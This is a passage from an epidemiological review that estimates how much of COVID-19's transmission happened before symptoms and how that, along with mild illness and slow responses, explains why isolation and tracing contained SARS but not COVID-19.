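| Depends only on time since infection | 49% (43–56%) | 38.9 |

The data clearly reject the last assumption, which Fraser and colleagues had also used for SARS. But the data barely distinguish the first two models, so the evidence for 65% over 56% is weak.

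The gap between those two percentages comes from how people behave once they feel ill. Suppose someone is infectious for two days before symptoms and three days after. If they infect others at the same rate throughout, 40% of transmission is presymptomatic. If they halve their contacts when symptoms start, the share rises to 57%, even though the virus is the same. In Hart and colleagues' best-fitting model, infectiousness dropped after symptoms began, and they thought changes in behaviour probably explained the drop.

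Errors in remembered dates can make estimates of presymptomatic spread too high or too low. If an infector forgets a first day of mild symptoms, any transmission on that day looks presymptomatic. If the person they infected forgets a first day of mild symptoms, the serial interval looks too long, and transmission seems to have happened later than it did. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Infectivity, susceptibility, and risk factors associated with SARS-CoV-2 transmission* that patients also remember recent contacts best, which tends to make intervals look short.

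Contact tracers can also get the links between patients wrong. If they assume that whoever fell ill first was the infector, they miss every case in which the infector fell ill second, and so understate presymptomatic spread. They also understate it if they overlook someone in the middle of a chain of infection, because they then record two short intervals between symptom onsets as one long one.

A further bias appears when cases are rising, because recently infected people are overrepresented. Suppose half of all transmission happens two days after infection, before symptoms, and half happens seven days after infection, when people are ill. If the epidemic doubles every five days, twice as many people are on day 2 of their infection as on day 7, so people without symptoms cause two-thirds of each day's new infections, although the true share is half. For the early epidemic in China, Ferretti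 and colleagues calculated that this effect would raise an underlying θ of 0.62 to an observed 0.68, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

### Faster isolation raises the share

Control measures affected the estimates much more, because quick isolation skews the recorded infections towards early ones, as it later did in Guangdong.

In Shenzhen, a city in southern China, health workers began searching for cases to isolate them sooner. *The contribution of pre-symptomatic infection to the transmission dynamics of COVID-2019* (Liu, Funk and Flasche, 2020) estimated that 12% to 28% of transmission was presymptomatic without this search and 21% to 46% with it.

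Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2*, used records of 15,648 close contacts in Hunan province to reconstruct who had infected whom among 1,178 infected people. Overall, 63.4% of transmission (60.2% to 67.2%) happened before symptoms. The share was 87.3% among patients isolated within two days of their first symptoms and 47.5% among those isolated after more than six days. At the start of the outbreak, the median patient entered isolation 5.4 days after falling ill. By early February, the median was slightly before symptoms began, because tracers were finding most patients through their contacts.

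Two teams estimated what the presymptomatic share of transmission would have been without control measures. Sun and colleagues adjusted the Hunan data for isolation and got about 52%, with infectiousness peaking 0.1 days before symptoms. In *The unmitigated profile of COVID-19 infectiousness*, Sender, Bar-On and colleagues (2022) instead used 77 transmission pairs from 12 Chinese datasets in which the infector had fallen ill by 17 January 2020, six days before the Wuhan lockdown. The average serial interval was 9.1 days, about twice that of the 873 pairs that included later cases. They estimated that only 20% of transmission was presymptomatic, with an interval of 6% to 32%.

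The cutoff date for including infectors affected Sender and colleagues' results more than anything else in their analysis. When they included infectors who fell ill up to 21 January or later, the typical time between infections dropped from almost eight days to under six, close to earlier estimates. This supports their view that control measures and growing awareness had affected those estimates. But the earliest pairs are the least reliable, because investigators in Wuhan were tracing an unfamiliar disease and probably missed some intermediate cases in chains of infection. Leaving out the longest tenth of intervals, or switching infector and infected in some pairs at random, shortened the estimated time between infections only modestly.

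The Hunan adjustment corrects for isolation, but people under lockdown may also have avoided others in ways that the model does not include. The presymptomatic share without control measures was therefore probably between a fifth and a half. Even the lower figure is well above the 11% that Fraser and colleagues gave as an upper limit for SARS.

A simple formula shows how far faster isolation could move the estimate. It comes from Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski (2020), in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*:

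θ with faster isolation = θ₀ / (θ₀ + (1 − θ₀) × D₂/D₁)

Here θ₀ is the initial share, and D₁ and D₂ are the average times from symptoms to isolation before and after the change. The formula assumes that patients are equally infectious throughout that time. Among 212 early patients, most of them in China, the average time from symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days in the first half of January to about 2 days by 22 January. If θ began at 20%, this change alone would raise it to 45%. So a low share before control measures is compatible with the 44% that He and colleagues found in later data.

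The θ and reproduction number used in the 2004 rule must therefore come from the same conditions. Sender and colleagues estimated an R0 of 2.2. If θ began at 20%, the faster hospital admission alone would bring R just below 1.

| | Before faster isolation | After |
|---|---|---|
| People infected before symptoms, per case | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| People infected after symptoms, per case | 1.76 | 0.54 |
| R | 2.20 | 0.98 |
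| θ | 20% | 45% |

Using 45% in the rule with an R0 of 2.2 would give a required isolation effectiveness of 99%, when the correct figure in this example is 68%. Researchers can avoid this mistake by multiplying θ by the R from the same place and time, which gives the number of people an average case infects before symptoms. That number has to be below 1 for isolation to work, and faster isolation does not change it.

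### People who never develop symptoms

The share of transmission caused by people who never fall ill remained much more uncertain. On 8 June 2020 Maria Van Kerkhove of WHO said that asymptomatic transmission was "very rare". After this caused confusion, she explained that in the contact tracing countries had reported to WHO, people without symptoms were much less likely to pass on the virus than people who became ill. She was referring to people who never develop symptoms, so her remark did not contradict the evidence for presymptomatic transmission.

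Some contact-tracing data suggested that people who never developed symptoms caused little of the spread. By early March, Singapore had traced 75 of its 92 locally infected patients to a known case or place, with help from the police. Ferretti and colleagues reasoned that many more links would have been missing if people who never fell ill were causing much of the spread. *Transmission frequency of COVID-19 through pre-symptomatic and asymptomatic patients in AJK* followed 7,168 contacts of 201 infected people in Azad Jammu and Kashmir, a region administered by Pakistan. Of the 64 contacts who caught the virus, 63 caught it from someone who later developed symptoms and only one from someone who never did. But the study included only 46 people who never developed symptoms, and it counted only contacts from the 24 hours before their infection was confirmed, so it would have missed anyone they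 infected earlier.

Other studies found a larger role for people without symptoms. In Hunan, Hu and colleagues found no difference in infectiousness between people with and without symptoms. Sun and colleagues, also studying Hunan, found no significant difference either, but cautioned that they had too few asymptomatic cases to detect one reliably.

Estimates from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with a large outbreak in February 2020, differed especially widely. One early analysis, based on people who tested positive, estimated that 18% of infected people never developed symptoms. *The contribution of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections to transmission on the Diamond Princess* estimated 74%, using a model that also included infections the tests had missed. In that model, asymptomatic people caused 69% of infections, with an interval of 20% to 85%. The data could not establish how infectious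 each asymptomatic person was, so many weakly infectious people fitted the data about as well as fewer, more infectious ones.

To estimate θ, the share of transmission from people who have no symptoms at the time, researchers had to assume how infectious people who never develop symptoms are. Ferretti and colleagues assumed they were a tenth as infectious as people with symptoms, and Johansson and colleagues assumed three-quarters. If 30% of infected people never develop symptoms, they cause about 4% of all transmission under the first assumption and 24% under the second. If 45% of transmission from everyone else happens before their symptoms start, θ would be 47% or 58%, respectively.

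## 2020 to 2022: What isolation, tracing and lockdown achieved against COVID-19

Suppose hospitals had isolated COVID-19 patients well enough to prevent 75% of transmission after symptoms began. With R0 at 3 and θ at 0.45, near the middle of the published estimates, the 2004 rule gives an R of 3 × (1 − 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.45), or about 1.76. For a disease with the same R0 but a θ of 0.10, close to the upper limit for SARS, the same isolation gives an R of about 0.98. If each outbreak began with 100 cases, the tenth generation would have about 29,000 new cases of COVID-19 and 78 of the SARS-like disease.

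Later variants were more transmissible. *The effective reproductive number of the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2* (Liu and Rocklöv, 2022) reports an average published R0 of 9.5 for Omicron, compared with 5.08 for Delta. The table applies the rule to all three viruses. It includes a θ of 0.20 because Sender and colleagues estimated that only a fifth of early transmission was presymptomatic.

| Virus | R0 | R if θ = 0.10, isolation 75% effective | R if θ = 0.20, isolation 75% effective | R if θ = 0.45, isolation 75% effective | R if θ = 0.45, perfect isolation |
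|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.76 | 1.35 |
| Delta | 5.08 | 1.65 | 2.03 | 2.98 | 2.29 |
| Omicron | 9.5 | 3.09 | 3.80 | 5.58 | 4.28 |

The R0 values for the variants are rough. Estimates for Delta run from about 3 to 8, according to *Biological Properties of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, and those for Omicron from 5.5 to 24. Omicron also arrived when many people already had some immunity, so it spread more slowly than you would expect from its R0. Estimates of its effective R at the time averaged 3.4.

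If θ was 0.20 for the original virus, isolation that was 83% effective could have stopped its growth, although few places isolated people quickly enough to achieve this. If θ was 0.45, even perfect isolation would not have been enough. Against Omicron, in a population without immunity, isolation would have to be more than 99% effective even with a θ of 0.10. Isolation would fail in practice against a virus this transmissible, even if the virus spread as late in the illness as SARS did.

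### What modellers predicted in 2020

In February 2020, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues simulated outbreaks starting from 5, 20 or 40 cases in a country the virus had just reached (*Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*). A few people caused most of the infections, as in SARS. Tracers found each infected contact with a set probability and isolated that person as soon as symptoms began. People the tracers missed were isolated an average of 3.8 days after falling ill, the delay in Singapore late in the SARS epidemic. They assumed that isolated people infected nobody, but that no one entered quarantine before having symptoms. An outbreak counted as controlled if transmission ended within 12 weeks and before the total reached 5,000 cases.

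In the main scenario, with an R0 of 2.5, 20 initial cases and 15% of transmission before symptoms, tracers had to find 80% of contacts to control about 90% of outbreaks. The same level of tracing controlled only 31% of outbreaks when the delay for missed cases rose to 9.1 days, as in the early weeks in Wuhan, and 37% when a tenth of infected people never developed noticeable symptoms. Many controlled outbreaks peaked at 25 to 100 new cases a week. At 20 contacts per case, 100 cases would mean tracing 2,000 people in a week.

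Hellewell and colleagues summarised these results as showing that highly effective tracing and isolation would be enough in most scenarios, but concluded at the end of the paper that the two measures would be insufficient in most plausible ones. The more pessimistic conclusion has held up better, because 15% was a low guess for θ. Their model isolates traced contacts no earlier than their first symptoms, so R cannot fall below R0 × θ. That limit is 0.38 if θ is 0.15, but 1.13 if θ is 0.45, in which case outbreaks would tend to grow even if tracers found every contact.

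Moghadas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020), in *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks*, used a higher θ. They simulated an outbreak with an R0 of 2.5 among 10,000 people with the age structure of New York City. When 17.9% of infected people never developed symptoms, presymptomatic people caused 48% of transmission and asymptomatic people caused 3.4%. More than 25% of the population was still infected even if everyone who developed symptoms isolated at the first one. When 30.8% never developed symptoms, the same isolation policy left more than 28% of the population infected.

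To keep infections below 1% of the population, health workers also had to find and isolate 33% of infected people without symptoms, or 42% assuming the larger asymptomatic share. The 2004 rule suggests a lower target. With θ at about 0.51, perfect isolation leaves R at 1.29, so preventing 22% of the remaining transmission would bring it to 1. The simulated target is probably higher because isolated people in the model still met up to three others a day, at home or in hospital.

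Sun and colleagues calculated how far isolation could, under ideal conditions, have lowered R in Hunan, where R0 was 2.19. They assumed that health workers found every infected person, including those without symptoms, and that nobody infected anyone once isolated. They varied only the speed of isolation, using the speeds from three periods of the province's epidemic.

| Period | Median time from symptoms to isolation | R if health workers find everyone |
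|---|---|---|
| Before 27 January 2020 | 5.4 days | 1.75 |
| 27 January to 4 February | In between | 1.46 |
| After 4 February | 0.1 days before symptoms | 1.01 |

Even the fastest isolation left R slightly above 1. The rule gives a similar figure of 1.16, which is 2.19 multiplied by 0.53, the share of infectiousness that came before symptoms. The result for the last period is lower because half the patients were already in isolation when they fell ill.

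Hunan nevertheless suppressed its outbreak by March, because it also restricted the whole population. Sun and colleagues estimated that if such measures cut transmission by 30%, health workers would have to find and isolate only 70% of infected people, on average when symptoms began. For a slower-growing epidemic with an R0 of about 1.57, they estimated that cutting transmission by 25% and isolating 42% of infected people would have been enough, even with an average delay of two days.

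In *Five approaches to the suppression of SARS-CoV-2 without intensive social distancing* (2021), Drake, Dahlin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model. Their parameters imply that an average case infects 1.8 people before symptoms, out of an R0 of 2.5, so finding and isolating sick people cannot end the outbreak alone. If masks, hygiene and smaller gatherings halve all transmission, the 1.8 falls to 0.9. To keep the total below 1, an average case must then infect fewer than 0.1 people after symptoms begin, which requires health workers to find about 90% of cases. Drake and colleagues considered this untenable because about a fifth of infected people have no symptoms. If health workers found half of all cases, more than 20% of the population would catch the virus with the general measures in place, and about 85% without them.

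### Quarantine and tracing by health workers

Hunan quarantined contacts more strictly than most places could. Health workers traced about 13 contacts for each infected person, moved them to medical observation centres and, from 7 February, tested all of them whether or not they felt ill. Everyone who tested positive went to hospital. Sun and colleagues estimated that only 4.3% of transmission happened after the infected person was isolated. They warned that isolation at home would probably work less well.

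Britain relied on isolation at home, and compliance was thought to be poor. *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission* estimates that British tracing could lower R by only about 10% to 15%, even with fast tests, wide coverage and good compliance. *Effectiveness and resource requirements of test, trace and isolate strategies for COVID* (He, Zaidi and colleagues, 2021) found that isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their households had a substantial benefit, and that tracing contacts outside the household reduced new infections by a further 5% to 15%.

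A data error in England provided more direct evidence. In September and October 2020, it kept 15,841 positive tests out of the reported figures and delayed the tracing of those people's contacts. Some areas had many more missed cases than others, for reasons unrelated to how fast the virus was spreading there. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber used these differences to estimate that, over the next six weeks, cases traced on time led to 63% fewer new infections than the missed cases did. This may be compatible with the modelled 10% to 15% reduction in R, because the effect compounds with each generation of infection and six weeks is about eight generations. If tracing lowers R by 12% in each generation, new cases in the eighth are 64% lower.

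Most other evidence is weak, because governments usually introduced tracing together with other measures. Littlecott, Herd and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population*, reviewed 25 studies of actual programmes and rated none at low risk of bias. Most of the studies found that testing, tracing and isolation reduced transmission, but the reviewers could not give a general figure for the reduction. The one randomised trial, in England, suggested that exposed people could take daily rapid tests for a week instead of isolating for ten days, as long as they kept testing negative.

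Contact tracers persistently struggled to work fast enough. The review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* concludes that health workers have two to three days from a person's first symptoms to isolate that person and quarantine at least 80% of the contacts. Omicron's shorter generation time made this harder. Rising case numbers also overwhelmed tracers, who in England reached fewer contacts per case during the peaks, when tracing was most needed.

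### Contact tracing by phone

Ferretti and colleagues had argued in 2020 that tracing contacts by interview was too slow for COVID-19 and that phones could warn them almost immediately. The health service in England and Wales launched an app to do this on 24 September 2020. It used Bluetooth to record other users' phones nearby. If a user tested positive and agreed to alert contacts, the app sent an instruction to isolate to users who had spent enough time close by. These could include strangers on a train, whom the infected person could not have named. Most alerts arrived within four hours.

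Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that the app's alerts prevented about one million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. The app could have had this effect despite limited coverage because small reductions in transmission accumulate. A measure that lowers R by 1% reduces new cases by 18% after 20 generations. Coverage peaked in June 2021, when 29% of people old enough to use the app had contact tracing switched on. If users mixed evenly with everyone else, both people had it on in only about 8% of meetings. Only about half of the users who tested positive agreed to alert their contacts.

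The best evidence that the app had an effect comes from a change to its settings on 29 October 2020. The new version sent 2.9 times as many alerts per infected user, and the estimated benefit rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Users who had recently received an alert usually had more than three times other users' odds of testing positive.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The evaluators had to assume how many people stayed at home after an alert, because nobody could observe it. An earlier evaluation used two methods to estimate how many cases the app prevented in its first three months, and got 284,000 with one and 594,000 with the other, according to *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*. Ferretti and Fraser, who had proposed this kind of app, also worked on the evaluation of its first year.

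*Identifying Barriers to the Adoption of Digital Contact Tracing Apps in England* reports that officials justified the app's £76 million development cost by saying it would avert another lockdown, but two more followed. In the summer of 2021 the app sent so many alerts that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in June to 10.6 million in September.

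### Testing almost everyone

Slovakia, a country of 5.5 million people, tried mass testing in the autumn of 2020 with rapid tests that gave results within half an hour. It tested four badly affected counties in late October, the whole country a week later, and the 45 worst-affected counties again a week after that. At least 83% of eligible people took part in each round. The tests gave 50,466 positive results, and everyone who tested positive had to quarantine, as did their household.

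*The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia* (Pavelka, Van-Zandvoort and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of people testing positive fell by 58% in one week in the counties that had a second round of national testing. After adjusting for attendance and other differences, the paper estimated that each round reduced infections by 56%, and that the two together reduced them by about 81% in two weeks.

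The government had tightened other restrictions over the same weeks, and Pavelka and colleagues could not fully separate their effects from those of testing. In their simulations of one county, neither testing nor the restrictions alone could produce such a large fall. Household quarantine mattered most in these simulations, where the share of people testing positive fell by 70% between the first two rounds with quarantine and by only 22% without it. The restrictions alone are unlikely to explain the fall, since primary schools and most workplaces stayed open, and a month-long lockdown in the United Kingdom that November reduced infections by only about 30%.

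Infections in Slovakia rose again in December despite stricter rules on contact. The campaign had needed large numbers of medical staff and soldiers, and the country could not keep repeating it. A round of testing isolates many infectious people at once, but it does not change how many people each remaining case infects. To keep R below 1, a country would have to test again every week or so, or combine occasional testing with other measures.

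### Restrictions on everyone

Lockdowns, school closures and limits on gatherings reduce transmission even from people whom nobody knows to be infected. The 2004 rule can include such restrictions through one more factor, c, the share of transmission they prevent:

R = R0 × (1 − c) × (1 − εI + εIθ)

This assumes that restrictions reduce transmission equally before and after symptoms. If isolation is 75% effective and θ is 0.45, restrictions have to prevent 43% of transmission to bring R down to 1 for the original virus, 66% for Delta and 82% for Omicron. If θ were 0.10, the original virus would require no restrictions, while Delta would require a 39% reduction and Omicron 68%.

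Presymptomatic spread therefore caused control based on symptoms to fail, but COVID-19 could still be controlled. To control it, governments had to restrict people who were not ill, nearly all of whom were also uninfected. They had needed to restrict far fewer such people to control SARS.

In Hunan, lockdown changed where people caught the virus. Sun and colleagues found that the odds of infection from a contact outside the family and social circle, such as on public transport, fell by almost half, while the odds of infection from a household contact rose by about 70%, probably because people spent more time together at home. The virus then spread mainly within households, where there was soon no one left to infect.

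How much each restriction contributed is still uncertain. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, reviewed 97 British studies, 85 of which were modelling studies. They found low-certainty evidence that lockdown was protective and judged the evidence for most other measures very uncertain or inconclusive. That uncertainty is mainly about individual measures, which governments seldom introduced one at a time. The places that ended local transmission are stronger evidence that a combination of measures could bring R below 1.

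### Places that ended local transmission

A country that has ended local transmission still has to stop travellers from bringing the virus back. If R is 3 and transmission is as uneven as it was in Hunan (a k of 0.30), one infected traveller has about a 37% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With ten infected arrivals a week, an outbreak is almost certain within days. If border quarantine stops 99% of the infected arrivals, an outbreak begins about every six months on average. Border quarantine could therefore give a country long periods without local cases, but the country also needed a way to end the occasional outbreak.

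New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020 and began a strict national lockdown six days later. From April, arriving travellers had to spend 14 days in supervised hotels. By early June the country had no known active cases, and it went 102 days without detecting local transmission. A cluster of 179 cases appeared in Auckland in August, and a regional lockdown, testing and tracing ended it.

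Taiwan ended local transmission without a national lockdown. It began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and later quarantined all arrivals for 14 days. *Investigation of the Efficiency of Mask Wearing, Contact Tracing, and Case Isolation* (Filonets, Solovchuk and colleagues, 2021) attributes Taiwan's early success to masks as well as isolation and tracing. Taiwan recorded no local cases for 253 days, from April to December 2020. This is consistent with the 2004 rule, because Taiwan did much more than isolate sick people, and early border controls left it with few chains of transmission to trace.

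China started from a much worse position. It locked down Wuhan for 76 days from 23 January 2020, and by mid-March was reporting days without new local cases. It then ended a long series of smaller outbreaks, including the Delta outbreak in Guangdong. In Nanjing's Delta outbreak in July and August 2021, R fell from 4.36 to below 1 in 12 days and the total stopped at 235 cases, according to *Dynamic characteristics of a COVID-19 outbreak in Nanjing, Jiangsu province, China*. Isolation alone would have had little chance of containing these outbreaks at Delta's R0, but mass testing and local lockdowns still contained them.

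The measures behind this success caused hardship in all three places. New Zealand's economic output fell by about a tenth in the quarter that included its first lockdown. Many of its citizens abroad could not get a place in the quarantine hotels, and in 2022 its High Court found that the system had unjustifiably kept some of them from coming home. In China, the authorities could seal off a district at short notice because of a few cases.

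More transmissible variants then made containment harder. In May 2021 the Alpha variant spread in Taiwan after an outbreak linked to airline crew, whose quarantine the government had shortened. More than 800 people died before school closures, limits on gatherings and tracing brought local cases back to zero in August. That same month, New Zealand locked down the whole country after finding a single Delta case, but this time the measures did not end transmission in Auckland. The government announced in October that it would move away from elimination. By then it was vaccinating people quickly, and most New Zealanders had protection against severe disease before they were exposed to the virus. Taiwan gave up elimination in the spring of 2022, after Omicron arrived.

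China kept trying to contain the virus for longer. It confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes for about two months in the spring of 2022, which brought an Omicron outbreak of more than 600,000 reported infections under control. By late November the country was reporting about 40,000 infections a day despite widespread restrictions, which people in several cities were protesting against. The government dropped most of its measures on 7 December, when many older people had not had a booster dose. The virus then infected most of the population within weeks, and one later study estimated nearly 1.9 million excess deaths in two months.

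The policy change and the variant both contributed to the end of elimination in China. Cases were rising before the government lifted restrictions, so its existing measures were no longer holding R below 1. A harsher lockdown had still brought R below 1 in Shanghai, but the authorities would have had to impose one in many cities at once, and again after each new introduction.

### The weeks before anyone acted

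When officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, the virus had probably been spreading for more than a month. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues compared the genomes of early samples and estimated in 2021 that the first person in Hubei province caught it between mid-October and mid-November.

Ruiyun Li, Jeffrey Shaman and colleagues used case reports and travel data to estimate that 86% of infections in China before 23 January 2020 went unrecorded. They estimated that each unrecorded case was about half as infectious as a recorded one, but that unrecorded cases had infected 79% of the people whose cases were recorded. These figures are not estimates of θ, because many of the people with unrecorded infections probably had symptoms but never took a test, either because their illness was mild or tests were scarce.

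Shengjie Lai, Andrew Tatem and colleagues estimated how many fewer cases China would have had by the end of February 2020 if it had introduced the same measures earlier. Simple exponential growth gives a check on their results. If cases grow at rate r, acting t days sooner reduces the total by a fraction of about 1 − e^(−rt). Sun and colleagues cite a growth rate for Wuhan of 0.15 a day from the raw case counts, but 0.08 a day after allowing for changes in how doctors defined a case.

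| Measures begin earlier by | Reduction estimated by Lai and colleagues | Growth of 0.15 a day | Growth of 0.08 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 66% | 65% | 43% |
| Two weeks | 86% | 88% | 67% |
| Three weeks | 95% | 96% | 81% |

The detailed simulation's result closely matches what growth of 0.15 a day would give. If the true rate was nearer 0.08, a week's head start would have prevented well under half of the cases instead of two-thirds. Both calculations assume the authorities would have imposed the same restrictions when they knew of far fewer cases. For the United States, Shaman's team estimated that starting social distancing a week sooner would have prevented roughly half of the deaths reported by 3 May 2020.

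Starting earlier would not have changed R0 or θ, so isolation alone would still have been insufficient if θ was 0.45. But it would have left fewer chains of transmission to find, and more of them would have died out by chance. In Hellewell and colleagues' simulations with an R0 of 2.5, more than 40% of outbreaks that began with five cases ended without any contact tracing. Tracing 80% of contacts controlled fewer than 80% of the outbreaks that began with 40 cases.

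## 2021 to 2026: How much of the difference presymptomatic spread explains

COVID-19 differed from SARS in more than the timing of infectiousness. In March 2020, Wilder-Smith, Chiew and Lee gave five possible reasons why it had already overtaken SARS in *Can we contain the COVID-19 outbreak with the same measures*. COVID-19 began in a large, well-connected city, people passed it on earlier in the illness, it was probably more transmissible, many cases were mild, and it spread widely in the community, whereas SARS had spread mainly in hospitals. A shorter generation time and slow government responses may also have contributed.

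| Candidate cause | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | About 2.7 in Hong Kong | Early estimates had a median of 2.79 and a mean of 3.28 |
| θ | Under 11% | 20% to 50% from presymptomatic people, plus a share from people who never fall ill |
| Mild illness | Most known patients needed hospital care | 81% of confirmed cases in China had no more than mild pneumonia |
| Average serial interval | 8.4 days | 4.6 to 9.1 days |
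| Main place of spread | Hospitals (over 90% of cases in Singapore) | Households and the community |
| Time before the first official report | About three months | Probably more than a month |
| Place of origin | Several cities in Guangdong | Wuhan, with over 11 million people |
| International spread | 29 countries and territories in total | 46 countries outside China by 28 February 2020 |
| Large-scale measures in China | After about five months | Within two months |

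Some of these differences explain less than they seem to. The R0 estimates for the two diseases overlap, since those for SARS in Hong Kong ran from 2 to 4. Travel out of China more than doubled in the decade before COVID-19, so more countries had to stop an outbreak, but this does not explain why so many of them failed. Wuhan's size made control harder, and more than five million people left the city shortly before its lockdown. But other big cities, including Beijing and Hong Kong, had large SARS outbreaks and ended them.

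China responded more slowly to SARS than to COVID-19. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* finds that the government used similar measures in 2003, but later and on a smaller scale. A nationwide response to SARS began only after the outbreak in Beijing in April. For COVID-19, the government set up a joint control system 44 days after the first known patient fell ill. A slow start in China therefore cannot by itself explain why COVID-19 spread worldwide and SARS did not.

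SARS spread in hospitals because it made people severely ill and they were most infectious late in the illness, so hospital spread is not really a separate cause. This leaves θ and mild illness as the main biological candidates for explaining why SARS was contained and COVID-19 was not.

### Changing one factor at a time

The table below uses the 2004 rule to show how much each difference matters. It starts from a disease like SARS, with an R0 of 2.7 and a θ of 0.10. Each row changes one value to a COVID-19 value and leaves the other at its SARS level.

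The rule has no term for mild illness, but patients with mild illness can go unrecognised and so not be isolated, which lowers the isolation efficacy, εI. If unrecognised patients cause half of all transmission after symptoms begin, and isolation prevents 90% of transmission from everyone else, εI is 45% overall. The figure of one half is illustrative, because no study has measured this share directly.

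| Value changed | R if isolation is 75% effective | R if isolation is 90% effective | Value at which R reaches 1, with 90% isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.51 | |
| R0 to 2.79 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| R0 to 3.28 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| θ to 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| θ to 0.45 | 1.59 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| Unrecognised share to 50% | 1.79 | 1.61 | 22% |

With 90% isolation, the difference in R0 is far too small to make the outbreak grow. Raising θ to 0.45 is enough, and so is failing to recognise half of the transmission after symptoms. With 75% isolation, the SARS-like disease is so close to the threshold that several small changes take it above that level.

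The same calculation can start from COVID-19 instead. The next table uses an R0 of 2.79, an unrecognised share of 50% and 90% isolation of recognised patients, then changes one or more values to their SARS level.

| Value returned to its SARS level | R if θ for COVID-19 is 0.45 | R if θ for COVID-19 is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| R0 | 2.03 | 1.73 |
| θ | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Recognition of patients with symptoms | 1.41 | 0.78 |
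| Both θ and recognition | 0.53 | 0.53 |

If θ was 0.45, presymptomatic spread and the failure to recognise every sick person were each enough to stop isolation from ending the COVID-19 outbreak. Removing only one of these obstacles would not have made isolation work, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the outcome to presymptomatic spread. If θ was 0.20, the outbreak would have grown or died out depending only on how well sick people were recognised.

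The rule leaves out the generation time, which affects how large an outbreak grows before anyone responds. *Pre‐symptomatic transmission of novel coronavirus in community settings* reported a median serial interval of 5.0 days in a small Shanghai cluster. At that interval, with an R0 of 2.7 and no response for 30 days, new cases per generation would multiply about 390-fold, compared with 35-fold at the SARS interval of 8.4 days. But the earliest COVID-19 transmission pairs, from before most control measures, had an average interval of 9.1 days. COVID-19 may therefore have spread from one person to the next no faster than SARS until people began isolating the sick.

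Delays in isolation probably mattered more, because after three days of symptoms a SARS patient was usually still becoming more infectious, while a COVID-19 patient was near or past peak infectiousness. The main calculation assumes immediate isolation, so it understates how much easier this timing made SARS to control.

### The case for presymptomatic spread

Better surveillance can find people who are mildly ill, but it cannot prevent the infections they cause before they have symptoms. The Hunan calculations assumed that health workers found every infected person, yet even perfect isolation at about the onset of symptoms left R at 1.01.

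Demers and colleagues modelled diseases that differed in the gap between becoming infectious and becoming ill. Diseases with more presymptomatic transmission were harder to control with a limited supply of tests. The best way to divide those tests between people with and without symptoms also depended on transmissibility and the length of the latent period, so more presymptomatic transmission did not always make testing people without symptoms a better use of them.

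In their 2026 review, Thompson and colleagues call the substantial share of infections from people without symptoms "a key reason" that the COVID-19 virus still circulates while SARS was contained. This is a judgement by experienced modellers, not a new estimate. It includes spread from people who never develop symptoms, so it does not apply to presymptomatic spread alone.

The main weakness of this case is the uncertainty about θ. The Hunan result relies on an estimate that about half of transmission would be presymptomatic without isolation. If the true share was 20%, perfect isolation at symptom onset would have reduced Hunan's R0 of 2.19 to 0.44.

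Defenders can reply that the 20% figure leaves out spread from people who never develop symptoms. If these people make up 30% of infections and are three-quarters as infectious as the rest, θ rises from 20% to about 39%. With an R0 of 2.79, perfect isolation would then leave R at 1.10. If they are only a tenth as infectious, θ is 23% and R is 0.65. On the low estimate of presymptomatic spread, whether perfect isolation brings R below 1 therefore depends on how infectious these people are.

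### The case for mild illness and slow responses

SARS was easier to recognise than COVID-19 and spread later in the course of infection. *A conceptual health state diagram for modelling the transmission* attributes the short SARS epidemics partly to these two features. China's first case definition for COVID-19 focused on pneumonia, so it excluded many of the people who were spreading the virus.

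The severity of SARS also gave the public a strong reason to cooperate, a factor the rule leaves out. In one survey in Singapore and Hong Kong, cited by Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 90% of respondents were willing to enter quarantine if necessary. Toronto had a second wave after SARS went unrecognised, even though the timing of its infectiousness had not changed.

Mild illness remained a large obstacle even after tests existed, during the weeks when cases were few enough for containment to be most feasible. Many countries had diagnostic tests for COVID-19 within two weeks of the first reports from China, so those who put more weight on presymptomatic spread can argue that testing made mild illness a smaller obstacle. However, supplies were far too small to test everyone who might be infected, and Demers and colleagues note that slow results limited the value of the tests that people did get.

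The two sides partly disagree about a definition, since θ depends on what counts as a symptom. Suppose θ means the share of transmission that happens before anyone could recognise the case. If 45% of transmission happens before symptoms, and half of the remaining 55% comes from unrecognised cases, this broader θ is 45% + 27.5%, or 72.5%. It explains much more of the difference between SARS and COVID-19, but "presymptomatic spread" is too narrow a name for it.

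Government choices explain the differences between countries better than they explain why SARS was contained and COVID-19 was not. *Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares six countries and finds that China, South Korea and Singapore, which tried to contain the virus, controlled it much better than the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which mainly tried to slow it. *The global community needs to swiftly ramp up the response* highlights South Korea, which lost control of its outbreak and regained it without a lockdown.

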